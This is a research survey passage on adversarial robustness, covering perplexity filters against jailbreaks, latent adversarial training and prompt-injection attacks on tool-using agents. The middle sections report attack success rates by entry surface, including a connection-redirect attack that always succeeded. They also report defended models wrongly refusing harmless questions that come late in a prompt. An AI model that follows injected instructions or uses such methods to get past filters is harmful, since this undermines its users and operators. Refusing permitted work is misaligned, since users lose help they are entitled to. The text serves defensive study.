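The attacker may submit any text in which every stretch of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276, a threshold met by 99.9% of ordinary text. This limit allows an occasional very rare pair of adjacent tokens but not a run of them. For example, if six of the seven pairs in a stretch each have a probability of 1 in 100 and the other has 1 in a billion, the perplexity is 1,000 and the stretch passes. If all seven have a probability of 1 in 100,000, the perplexity is 100,000 and the stretch fails.

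A neural network could also estimate the probabilities, but a table of counts avoids two problems. With a neural network, the limit would differ from model to model, and an attacker might fool the network that defines it.

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten models with 300 harmful requests. The filter stopped almost all attempts by the two attacks that ignored fluency. The researchers then adapted all five attacks to stay within the limit during the search, and the strongest still succeeded 82% of the time on average, compared with 89% without a limit. Average robust accuracy on this neighbourhood was therefore at most 18%, if the judge's verdicts are accurate.

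A stricter limit reduces attack success further but rejects more ordinary text. At a threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary text, the strongest attack rarely exceeded 25% success on one Llama 2 model. The rejection rate also depends heavily on language, because the counts come from an officially English collection. The original filter rejected 0.3% of the harmful requests in English, 29.0% in German, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish, but none in Chinese.

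Kumar and colleagues point out that someone misusing a chatbot has no reason of their own to write fluently. The perplexity limit is therefore a realistic constraint on such a person only if the provider runs a perplexity filter.

### Changes to internal activations

Because text cannot change in arbitrarily small steps, searching for harmful prompts is slow, and adversarial training has to repeat the search throughout training. Many researchers avoid this search by altering the model's internal representations instead of the text.

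In *latent adversarial training*, the model is split into two steps. A function f turns the prompt x into internal activations, and g turns these into an answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use an l2 ball around the activations:

{ f(x) + δ : ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

The inner step finds the perturbation δ that makes a particular harmful answer most likely, and the outer step trains the model to refuse despite it. Activations are continuous, so projected gradient descent works as it does for images. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, with a separate budget for each, and only at the prompt's token positions.

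They combined this with a similar method that alters the token embeddings at the model's input. The combination needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than a defence trained on real token attacks, and about 36 times less processor time. On a Llama 3 model, five kinds of attack succeeded between 1.0% and 14.3% of the time after ordinary refusal training, and between 0% and 6.8% with the combined method. The model scored 61.3% on a general knowledge test instead of 63.9%. The researchers could still find prompts by hand that got past the defence.

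*MixAT* (2025) notes that altered embeddings generally correspond to no real tokens. The training set therefore contains states that no prompt can produce, much as a malware detector's feature space contains feature lists that no program has. The training set can also miss real attacks, since a differently worded prompt may produce activations far outside the ball. A proof that the model is safe on the whole ball would establish little about its safety on prompts until someone worked out which prompts fall inside the ball.

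The method nevertheless works against real prompts. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports that training on altered embeddings considerably improves resistance to token attacks, with several orders of magnitude less compute than training on the token attacks themselves. *MixAT* includes some token attacks during training to narrow the gap between altered embeddings and real prompts.

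### Attacker-controlled context in agents

An *agent* is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or an email account. It reads text from many sources, some of which may be hostile. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in that text, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's.

The neighbourhood idea fits agents better than chatbots. The user's task and a set of documents that nobody has tampered with provide a starting point, and some errors are easy to identify, such as sending an email the user didn't request. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) treats an attack through an outside source as a special case of an altered input.

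Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, a benchmark from October, write the text that an agent sees as

c = (h, p, S, R)

Here h is the developer's fixed instructions, p is the user's task, S contains the descriptions of the available tools, and R contains the tools' responses so far. If an attacker controls only the responses, the neighbourhood N(c) fixes h, p and S and allows any string in R. N(c) usually has no budget, because a web page can be long and the user may never see it. N(c) also changes as the agent works, because the pages the agent opens depend on what it has already read.

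COPEX tests agents that connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. It sorts attacks by the surface through which they enter. Birhan and colleagues tested nine models available by May 2026, keeping the rest of the system fixed. They used five versions of each of 25 attack types and ran each version three times on every model. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

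| Entry surface | What the attacker controls | Attack types | Mean | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model/agent | The user's task and content that feeds into it | 4 | 58.3 | 33.3 to 76.7 |
| Client | How the connecting software reads and assembles the context | 7 | 67.7 | 37.1 to 98.1 |
| Server/tool | Tool descriptions, responses and behaviour | 11 | 62.5 | 44.2 to 73.9 |
| Transport | Data and connections between client and tools | 3 | 71.4 | 60.0 to 80.0 |

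Across all attacks, success rates ranged from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3. A model's rank depended on the surface. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate on two surfaces but an above-average rate of 73.3% on transport attacks.

Birhan and colleagues warn that the averages do not show which surface is hardest to secure. One client attack and one transport attack succeeded in every trial. Without these two attacks, all four averages lie between 57% and 63%. Within the server/tool surface, success rates for individual attack types ranged from 0.7% to 94.8%.

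The transport attack that always succeeded redirects the connection without changing anything the model reads, so the system would fail even if the model responded correctly to every context in N(c). The security notion of an attack surface covers this failure, but a neighbourhood defined on the model's context does not.

In a smaller test with four models and eight attacks, Birhan and colleagues added a second model that scanned text for attacks. Scanning the user's task lowered the attacks' mean success rate from 80.6% to 50.6%, scanning tool descriptions and responses lowered it to 53.8%, and doing both lowered it to 41.2%. They ran each version only once, so these figures are rough. Scanning made no difference to the redirected connection. Scanning a tool's response also cannot undo what the tool has already done.

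### Restricting untrusted text or training the model to resist it

A developer can train a model to ignore injected instructions, or design the agent so that untrusted text cannot trigger dangerous actions. Training tries to make the model respond correctly to every input in the neighbourhood, without changing the neighbourhood itself. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) describes StruQ, which puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains the model to obey only the instruction channel. The attacker can still write any string in the data channel, and there is no proof that the model will ignore every injected instruction. *SecPO* (2026) reports that an automated search rarely found an effective injection after the model's 30th training step, but this result is an attack accuracy and does not guarantee that other searches would fail.

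Restricting the agent works more like removing a field from the spam filter's attack surface. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes designs in which a privileged agent chooses the actions and a quarantined agent reads untrusted text but cannot pass that text to the privileged agent. An injection can then mislead the quarantined agent without replacing the privileged agent's task.

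Suppose an agent compares flight prices, and its quarantined part may return only a whole number from 0 to 9,999. Whatever a web page contains, the privileged part receives one of 10,000 values, and a developer could test them all. A false price on a page can still lead the agent to book the wrong flight, but the page cannot make it send an email. The restriction also prevents the agent from following legitimate instructions on a page, such as how to claim a discount.

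According to the paper on privilege separation, trained models and injection detectors often do well on fixed tests but fail against attackers who adapt to them. Maloyan's defences for MCP agents include a table of the tool calls allowed in each session, isolation, and signed messages. Together, the defences reduced average attack success from 53.7% to 12.4% across 847 scenarios, so the table may account for only part of the improvement.

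Training can also teach a model the wrong rule. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) examines StruQ and SecAlign, another training defence. The attacks in the training data follow a few patterns and often come late in the prompt, so a model can do well in training by treating whatever comes last as suspect.

To test this, Li and colleagues put two harmless questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, into one prompt. The table gives the results in percent.

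| Model | Defence | First question refused | Second question refused | First answered correctly | Second answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5 | 4.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 | 55.0 | 29.5 |
| Mistral | None | 2.7 | 2.3 | 45.5 | 48.6 |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 | 29.9 | 19.1 |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 | 30.8 | 3.8 |

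Neither question contains an attack, so something other than harmful intent must be causing the refusals. A model that relies on position may also miss an injection that appears earlier, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

Their evidence for two other cues is weaker. One cue is words common in attacks, which they report cause refusals of harmless prompts. The trained models refused harmless prompts with such words at most 15.9 percentage points more often than ordinary harmless prompts, and in one case slightly less often. Among separate filters that screen prompts, the largest difference was 49.4 points. But removing the words lowered that filter's refusal rate by only 10.9 points, so most of the difference probably came from other features of the prompts.

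They also conclude that the defences generalise badly to unfamiliar topics. Most of the average scores behind this conclusion match those from the two-question prompts, so they mix the effect of topic with the effect of position. The scores on the first questions in the table are better evidence, because position should not lower them. The defended models still scored 8 to 16 points lower on these questions, which could be because the topics were unfamiliar or because the training reduced the models' general ability.

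## When an allowed change alters the correct answer

The formula for robust error uses the starting point's label for every member of N(x), even though an allowed change to a photograph can change its correct label. Suppose an allowed change turns a picture of a bird into a picture of a deer. The formula then counts the correct answer, "deer", as an error and treats a classifier that still answers "bird" as robust. This problem doesn't arise when a user asks a chatbot how to build a weapon, because the chatbot should refuse however the request is worded.

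### Three definitions of a successful attack

Let h(x) be the classifier's answer on x and c(x) the correct answer. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature:

- *Prediction change*: h(z) ≠ h(x). The answer on the altered input differs from the answer on the original.
- *Corrupted instance*: h(z) ≠ c(x). The answer on the altered input differs from the correct label of the original.
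- *Error region*: h(z) ≠ c(z). The answer is wrong for the altered input.

Under each definition, the error is the share of inputs x whose neighbourhood contains at least one such z. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) call the corrupted-instance error *constant in the ball* and the error-region error *exact in the ball*. The usual formula for robust error is the corrupted-instance version. All three definitions agree if the classifier is right on every unaltered input and no allowed change alters the correct label.

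They can disagree completely when the second condition fails. Suppose x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the correct label is the sign of x, and an attacker can move x by up to 0.5. The table compares three classifiers.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive above 0 (perfect) | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Positive above 0.1 | 5% | 50% | 50% | 55% |
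| Always positive | 50% | 0% | 50% | 75% |

Half of all points lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the attacker can push any of them across zero. The perfect classifier then correctly changes its answer, but two of the definitions count this as an error. The classifier with its threshold at 0.1 is wrong only between 0 and 0.1, but the attacker can reach that interval from anywhere between −0.5 and 0.6, which covers 55% of the points.

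Under the corrupted-instance definition, the perfect classifier gets the same score as the one that ignores its input. No classifier can get an error below 50% in that column, because the neighbourhoods of positive and negative points overlap. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the extreme case where the attacker can reach every input. The best classifier is then a constant function under the corrupted-instance definition, but the correct function under the error-region definition.

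Even a tiny budget can let an attacker change the correct answer. Gourdeau and colleagues consider inputs made of bits, where the label depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct label, so the correct rule has a corrupted-instance error of 100% against an attacker who can flip one bit.

A bad rule can also look robust. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that answer "yes" only if every feature on a list is present. Suppose the correct rule lists two features, a learned rule lists those two and 18 others, and each feature is present in half of all inputs. The learned rule seems robust only because it almost always answers "no". A typical input lacks about ten of the 20 features, so an attacker needs ten changes on average to alter the rule's answer. But at most three changes are enough to make the rule wrong.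 The attacker adds whichever of the correct rule's two features are missing, which makes "yes" the correct answer, and if the other 18 are all present, removes one of those so that the learned rule answers "no".

### Why researchers rarely measure the error region

The error-region definition is closest to the ordinary meaning of a mistake, and Diochnos et al. and Gourdeau et al. both prefer it. The corrupted-instance definition is more common because it needs only the label of x, which comes with the dataset. Measuring the error region requires the correct label of every z in the neighbourhood, so for photographs, a person would have to look at each altered image.

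Natural data may not determine the correct labels of altered inputs. In an example from Gourdeau and colleagues, the first two bits of every natural input are equal, and the correct label is the value of one of them. No number of natural examples can reveal which one, so they can't show whether the correct label changes when an attacker flips the first bit.

Synthetic data avoid the difficulty, because the researcher who writes the labelling rule can apply it to any input. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) used this approach for classifiers that label the nodes of a network partly by their connections. In one setting, the attacker could change two more connections than the node had. For 99.4% of the nodes tested, at least one allowed change altered the correct label.

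### Too sensitive or too insensitive

An attacker can exploit a classifier that reacts to irrelevant changes or one that ignores relevant changes. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the term *invariance-based adversarial examples* for inputs altered so that the correct label changes but the classifier's response does not. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues restricted the term to changes within a budget. Without a budget, an attacker could replace an "8" with an ordinary "3" that the classifier misreads as "8", and the "3" would count as an invariance-based adversarial example.

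Tramèr and colleagues argue that training on a norm ball cannot prevent both kinds of failure. For an image x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters its correct label. Norms match human perception poorly, so some changes larger than ε* do not alter that label. In one of their examples, a change with an l2 size of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

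Any single training radius leaves at least one of two problems. If the radius is below ε*, the classifier may still fail on larger changes that don't matter. If it is above ε*, training teaches the classifier to ignore a change that does matter.

They tested this on MNIST digits, the only images for which anyone had achieved robustness to large changes. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then moved the original towards that image within an l0 or l-infinity limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

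The next table gives the percentage of changes that succeeded, then the percentage of the time that each of three networks agreed with people. The network columns cover only altered images for which the most common human answer was a new digit. Binary-ABS is a defence by Schott and colleagues.

| Limit | New digit, automated | New digit, by hand | Undefended network | Trained against l-infinity, 0.3 | Binary-ABS |
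|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 55 | – | 80 | 56 | 47 |
| l-infinity, 0.3 | 21 | 26 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| l-infinity, 0.4 | 37 | 88 | 51 | 16 | 8 |

The successful l0 changes altered about 26 pixels on average. In every row, both defended networks agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. The undefended network also did badly at 0.3, so robust training made an existing weakness worse. These percentages come from small sets of images, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks with radii from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger radii agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Even radii below 0.1 made networks more vulnerable than undefended ones. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported this effect for norm-bounded training in general.

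A robustness certificate can also hide this problem. Zhang and colleagues had proved that one network kept the original label on 87% of test digits under any l-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images at that limit, the network matched the original labels 96% of the time but the labels people gave only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it only shows that the network keeps the original label, which is no longer the right answer for many of these images.

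Such networks can still have high standard accuracy because MNIST images are centred and cleaned. Images halfway between a "3" and a "5" almost never occur in the training or test data, so ignoring the difference does not lower accuracy on that data. A network can also rely on cues that survive large changes but do not define the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the problem by rotating and shifting the training images, which made such cues less reliable. The labels from networks trained this way matched people's labels more often, but networks trained with large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

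### Do standard budgets change what people see?

A budget of 0.3 is about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so the MNIST results do not show that the usual budget is too large. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the 8/255 budget with human judges. Their best network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack. Three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 then classified the altered versions of the other 2,629 images, which the network had got wrong. Each judge also rated their confidence as high or low.

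An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four human judges gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 28% of the network's failures and 7% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most judges made the same mistake as the network, because the picture now seemed to show the wrong object. The rest showed no clear object. The judges' accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the same images before the attack.

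If people would have labelled the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately extrapolated from many training runs to predict that the robust accuracy of networks would level off near 90%, and they suggest that invalid images explain the limit. The two figures may agree partly by chance. The 90.46% figure also does not measure human robustness, because the attack targeted a network, not people.

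Most of the network's errors were still genuine. After the researchers removed the 727 images from the test, the network's accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose from 90.46% to 96.46%. Robust accuracy assumes that allowed changes preserve the correct answer. This is false for some CIFAR-10 images at the standard budget, but it explains only part of the gap between networks and people.

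The study was small, and its judges knew what the research was about. The proposed remedy is to leave such images out of the benchmark, but the 727 images came from attacks on one network, and an attack on another network might make different images invalid. Removing an image also removes all the valid changes to it, some of which might have fooled the network too.

Changes that fool an undefended network usually look like faint noise, whereas changes that fool a robust network often resemble the wrong class. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compares the two on larger photographs from ImageNet. Online participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories, such as "dog" or "crab".

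When the researchers used an undefended network to design the changes, people's answers hardly changed. When they used a network trained to resist l2 changes of size up to 3, changes of size 30 altered about 90% of people's answers. Changes designed to suggest a particular category made people choose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Longer viewing times, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

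A change of size 30 is ten times the standard l2 budget for ImageNet. Spread evenly, it would alter each colour value by about 20 steps out of 255. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random changes of this size do not affect what people see, so random noise is a poor test of whether a neighbourhood preserves labels. But their main result provides little evidence about the much smaller standard budget.

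In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports that changes within 8/255 made a lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mistake a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Fort had produced the images by attacking a defence that combines a network's answers at several resolutions, and suggests that many successful attacks on this defence also change what people see.

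Two images are too few to tell how common this is, and the defence has other weaknesses. An earlier attack on it exceeded the perturbation budget by mistake. Each of up to 20 rounds stayed within 8/255 of the previous round's image, so the total change could reach 160/255. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) corrected this error and still reduced the defence's accuracy from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10.

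### Do robust networks draw the same boundaries as people?

Attacks on robust networks can mislead people, so these networks might divide images into classes much as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), using four networks trained on ImageNet to resist l-infinity changes of up to 4/255. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, for example about whether a picture showed a lion or a race car. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

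On pictures designed to make two networks give opposite answers, each of the four networks matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority view of the other participants matched those choices at least 85.0% of the time. The networks' scores look worse than they are, because only one network in each pair could agree with a person, so the average across the four had to be about 50%. The comparison does show that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others.

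Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to produce the pictures, provide better evidence. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These pictures were unusually hard for robust networks, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs. Even so, a robust network is not a reliable substitute for human judgement of altered images.

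### Fitting the neighbourhood to the input

One remedy is to shrink the neighbourhood wherever another class is close. On the number line, the rule could let the attacker move x by up to 0.5 but never past zero. The perfect classifier then has no error under the corrupted-instance definition. Two papers develop this idea mathematically. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes a robustness requirement that depends on how far apart the classes are at each point. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) is about finding the most robust classifier among those with the highest possible standard accuracy.

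Cutting neighbourhoods at the true boundary requires knowing where it is, which would already solve the classification task. Tramèr and colleagues prove a related result about distances. If a distance always placed two images of the same class closer together than two of different classes, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every other image by its nearest example. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as classifying perfectly.

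Cut neighbourhoods also fail to detect a classifier that is too insensitive. Suppose the only natural inputs are −1 and 0.2, and a classifier answers "positive" above −0.4. With a radius of 0.5 and a cut at zero, the neighbourhoods run from −1.5 to −0.5 and from 0 to 0.7. The classifier is right throughout both, so its measured error is zero. But an attacker can move 0.2 down by 0.3 to −0.1, where the classifier is wrong. The measurement misses this mistake because the cut removes the inputs between −0.3 and 0.

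Researchers have to estimate where the boundary lies. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) replaces each norm ball with a Voronoi cell, which contains every input closer to a given training example than to any other. Cells are smaller near examples of another class. But the method measures closeness with a norm, and the true boundary need not lie halfway between two examples.

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) gives each training image its own l-infinity radius. After an initial period with a fixed radius, the method attacks each image at a radius slightly larger than its current one. The radius grows if the network still classifies the image correctly, and shrinks if the network fails at both the new radius and the old one.

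On CIFAR-10, this raised one network's standard accuracy from 83.20% to 87.26%, while its accuracy under attack at 8/255 fell only from 42.36% to 41.16%. On ImageNet, standard accuracy rose from 50.99% to 62.71%, but accuracy under attack at 16/255 fell further, from 35.82% to 22.72%.

The method shrinks an image's radius whenever an attack on the network being trained succeeds, whether the image has really changed class or the network has made a mistake. Balaji and colleagues observed that images with small radii often looked ambiguous to them, which suggests that the radii partly reflect real class boundaries. But the method may also reduce protection where the network is weakest. The lower score at 16/255 does not settle whether it does, because the usual test also counts a correct change of answer as an error. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*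 (2024) reports that MMA, another method with individual radii, was no more robust under AutoAttack than ordinary adversarial training.

Training can also treat images in the same neighbourhood differently. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) considers CIFAR-10 changes of up to 16/255, some of which alter what people see. In ordinary adversarial training, raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered one network's standard accuracy from 81.12% to 64.93%. The paper's method alternates between two kinds of altered image. For changes that should preserve the label, the attack includes a penalty on LPIPS, the perceptual distance, and the network learns to keep its answer. For changes that may alter the label, the network learns to output a mixture of its answers on the original image and on a strongly altered version.

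Nobody labels the altered images during this training, so the network's own predictions again replace human judgement. The results of Reznik and colleagues make that substitution doubtful. Addepalli and colleagues also assumed that every change within 8/255 preserves the label, but a later human test by Bartoldson and colleagues contradicted this.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) changes the training goal but keeps the same neighbourhood. Much like the error-region definition, the new goal requires the model's answer to change when the correct answer does, rather than stay the same throughout N(x). In theory, this removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy, but some conflict remains when training data are limited, because they contain too little information about the correct answers for altered inputs.

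## How the neighbourhood limits accuracy and learning

More training data can lower a classifier's robust error, but only down to a limit that depends on the neighbourhood function. If two inputs have different labels and their neighbourhoods overlap, an attacker can turn either one into the same altered input z. The classifier gives only one answer for z, so it must fail on at least one of the two inputs.

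### The lowest possible robust error

Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the lowest robust error that any classifier can achieve on a dataset with k examples from each of two classes. They link any two examples that have different labels and overlapping neighbourhoods, then form as many linked pairs as possible, using each example at most once. Every classifier fails on at least one example in each pair, because it can give only one label to a point that both neighbourhoods share. If there are M pairs, its robust error is therefore at least M/(2k).

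Some classifier achieves exactly this error. By a theorem of König and Egerváry, removing M well-chosen examples eliminates every overlap between the classes. A classifier can give up on those examples and be right on the whole neighbourhood of every other one. For example, if a picture of a 7 overlaps with three pictures of a 3, all three overlaps involve the 7, so M is 1. A classifier that gives up on the 7 can still get all three 3s right.

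The earlier example of four points on a line had 0 and 1 in class A, and 2 and 4 in class B. With a threshold at 1.5 and a radius of 0.75, robust accuracy was 50%. At that radius, the neighbourhoods of 1 and 2 are the only ones from different classes that overlap, so the lowest possible robust error is 25%. Moving the threshold to 1.25 achieves this because it leaves only the point 1 open to attack. At radius 2, both points in A overlap with both points in B. Robust accuracy then cannot exceed 50%, which a classifier can reach by ignoring its input and always predicting the same class.

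For a whole population, the pairing becomes a problem in *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Each portion of one class is matched with an equal portion of the other, at a cost of 0 if their neighbourhoods overlap and 1 if they do not. If the classes are equally common and C is the lowest average cost, then

lowest robust error = (1 − C) / 2

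The limit is zero when no neighbourhoods overlap (C = 1) and 50% when every example can be matched to one whose neighbourhood overlaps its own (C = 0).

### Trained networks are far from the limit

Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the limit for classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They used 2,000 training images from each class and measured changes by l2 distance. Two l2 balls of radius β overlap when their centres are at most 2β apart, so the calculation needs only the distances between images.

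They then attacked adversarially trained networks on the same images. The networks' error was above the limit, and the gap grew with the budget, especially on CIFAR-10. Training failed completely above budgets of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The true gap may be larger, because a stronger attack could find more errors.

With more than two classes, the best achievable accuracy depends on more than which pairs of neighbourhoods overlap. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, consider three equally common examples from different classes. If each pair of neighbourhoods overlaps but no point lies in all three, a classifier can choose at random between the two possible classes in each overlap and be right half the time on every example. Without randomness, it can be right throughout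 the neighbourhood of only one example. If all three neighbourhoods share a point, no classifier can average more than one third accuracy, even with randomness.

To cover all such cases, let p(v) be the probability of example v, and q(v) the probability that the classifier is right on it under the worst attack. The highest robust accuracy is the largest value of

Σ p(v) q(v)

such that the q(v) add up to at most 1 in every group of examples from different classes whose neighbourhoods share a point. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, but the number of groups can be enormous.

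Most large groups seem not to matter at moderate budgets. On CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, and adding them did not change the bound calculated from pairs. In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (2024), García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues used 100 images from each of ten classes and found that, for both l2 and l-infinity, including groups of three barely changed the bound while it was below 30%. Leaving out large groups can only lower the bound, so the lower bound still holds for every classifier. Their method builds on a formulation from *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2022), and *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends such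 bounds to other ways of scoring errors.

The gap between the lowest possible error and the error reached in training is wider with more classes. Dai and colleagues report that, for planes, birds and ships in CIFAR-10, adversarial training could not get the error much below 60% at a perturbation budget where the limit was near zero. They also compared the limit for all ten classes with the best certified networks on a public leaderboard.

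| Images | l2 budget | Lowest possible robust error | Best certified network's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0% | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0% | 80% |

The customary l2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so overlap between the training images does not explain why networks make errors at that budget. But a limit of zero means only that no two training images from different classes are close enough to overlap, and a larger collection might contain closer pairs. The best classifier in the calculation can also memorise every image, whereas a useful network has to work on new ones.

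García Trillos and colleagues suggest using the bound to choose a budget before running adversarial training. They treat a bound of 20% as a sign that the budget is too large. The bound can rule out budgets this way, but the small samples make it optimistic, so a low value does not show that a budget is reasonable.

The exact limit can also jump when the data barely change. In a three-class example from *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026), the lowest possible robust error is 2/3 if all three classes are just close enough for an attacker to move them to the same point, but 1/3 if one class is slightly too far away.

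### A Gaussian example

Bhagoji and colleagues also derived an exact formula for two classes with Gaussian noise. In the following example, each input has 101 coordinates. The first, a strong clue to the class, averages 2 in one class and −2 in the other. The remaining hundred, each a weak clue, average 0.2 and −0.2. All have independent noise with standard deviation 1, and the classes are equally common.

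Let μ be the list of averages for the first class. An attacker with budget β can shift the score of a linear classifier with weights w by β times their dual norm, written ‖w‖*, so the robust error is

Q( (Σ wᵢμᵢ − β‖w‖*) / ‖w‖₂ )

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The table gives the robust error in percent for three choices of weights.

| Strong weight | Each weak weight | No attacker | l2, 0.2 | l-infinity, 0.1 | l-infinity, 0.2 |
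|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 10.2 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

The lowest error rate in each column is the best that any classifier can achieve, linear or not. In the last column, the attacker can move every coordinate by 0.2 towards the other class, so the weak coordinates average zero in both classes and carry no information. The strong coordinate averages 1.8 in one class and −1.8 in the other. Even someone who knows about the attack can do no better than check its sign, which is wrong Q(1.8) ≈ 3.6% of the time. The classifier in the last row uses this rule.

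An l2 attacker with the same budget does much less damage. Its best attack shifts the whole input by 0.2 in the direction that separates the classes, which leaves each average 2.63 from zero instead of 2.83. The weak coordinates barely change because the attacker has to divide the 0.2 among all of them.

The example also shows when robustness reduces accuracy. Against the l-infinity attacker with budget 0.2, switching from the first row's weights to the last row's cuts the robust error from 10.2% to 3.6% but raises the ordinary error from 0.2% to 2.3%. For the smaller l-infinity budget, the best compromise keeps the weak coordinates but halves their weights. The first row's weights are best both without an attack and against the l2 attacker, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict in that case.

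Bhagoji and colleagues show that the conflict disappears whenever the attacker's norm matches the shape of the noise, as l2 does when the noise is equally strong in every direction. Networks and photographs are far more complicated, but a similar mismatch may be part of why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy.

### Which features are non-robust?

Together, the hundred weak coordinates are exactly as informative as the strong one. Whether they are robust depends on the attacker. The next table shows the percentage error of a classifier that uses only the strong coordinate and of one that sums only the weak ones.

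| Coordinates used | No attacker | l2, 0.2 | l-infinity, 0.2 | l1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strong one | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 50 |
| The hundred weak ones | 2.3 | 3.6 | 50 | 3.6 |

An l-infinity attacker can erase all the weak coordinates at once but only slightly reduce the strong one. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can erase the strong coordinate, but using the same budget on the weak ones reduces their expected total only from 20 to 18. The l2 attacker affects both classifiers equally.

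*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily change. People do not notice these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy does not penalise it for using them.

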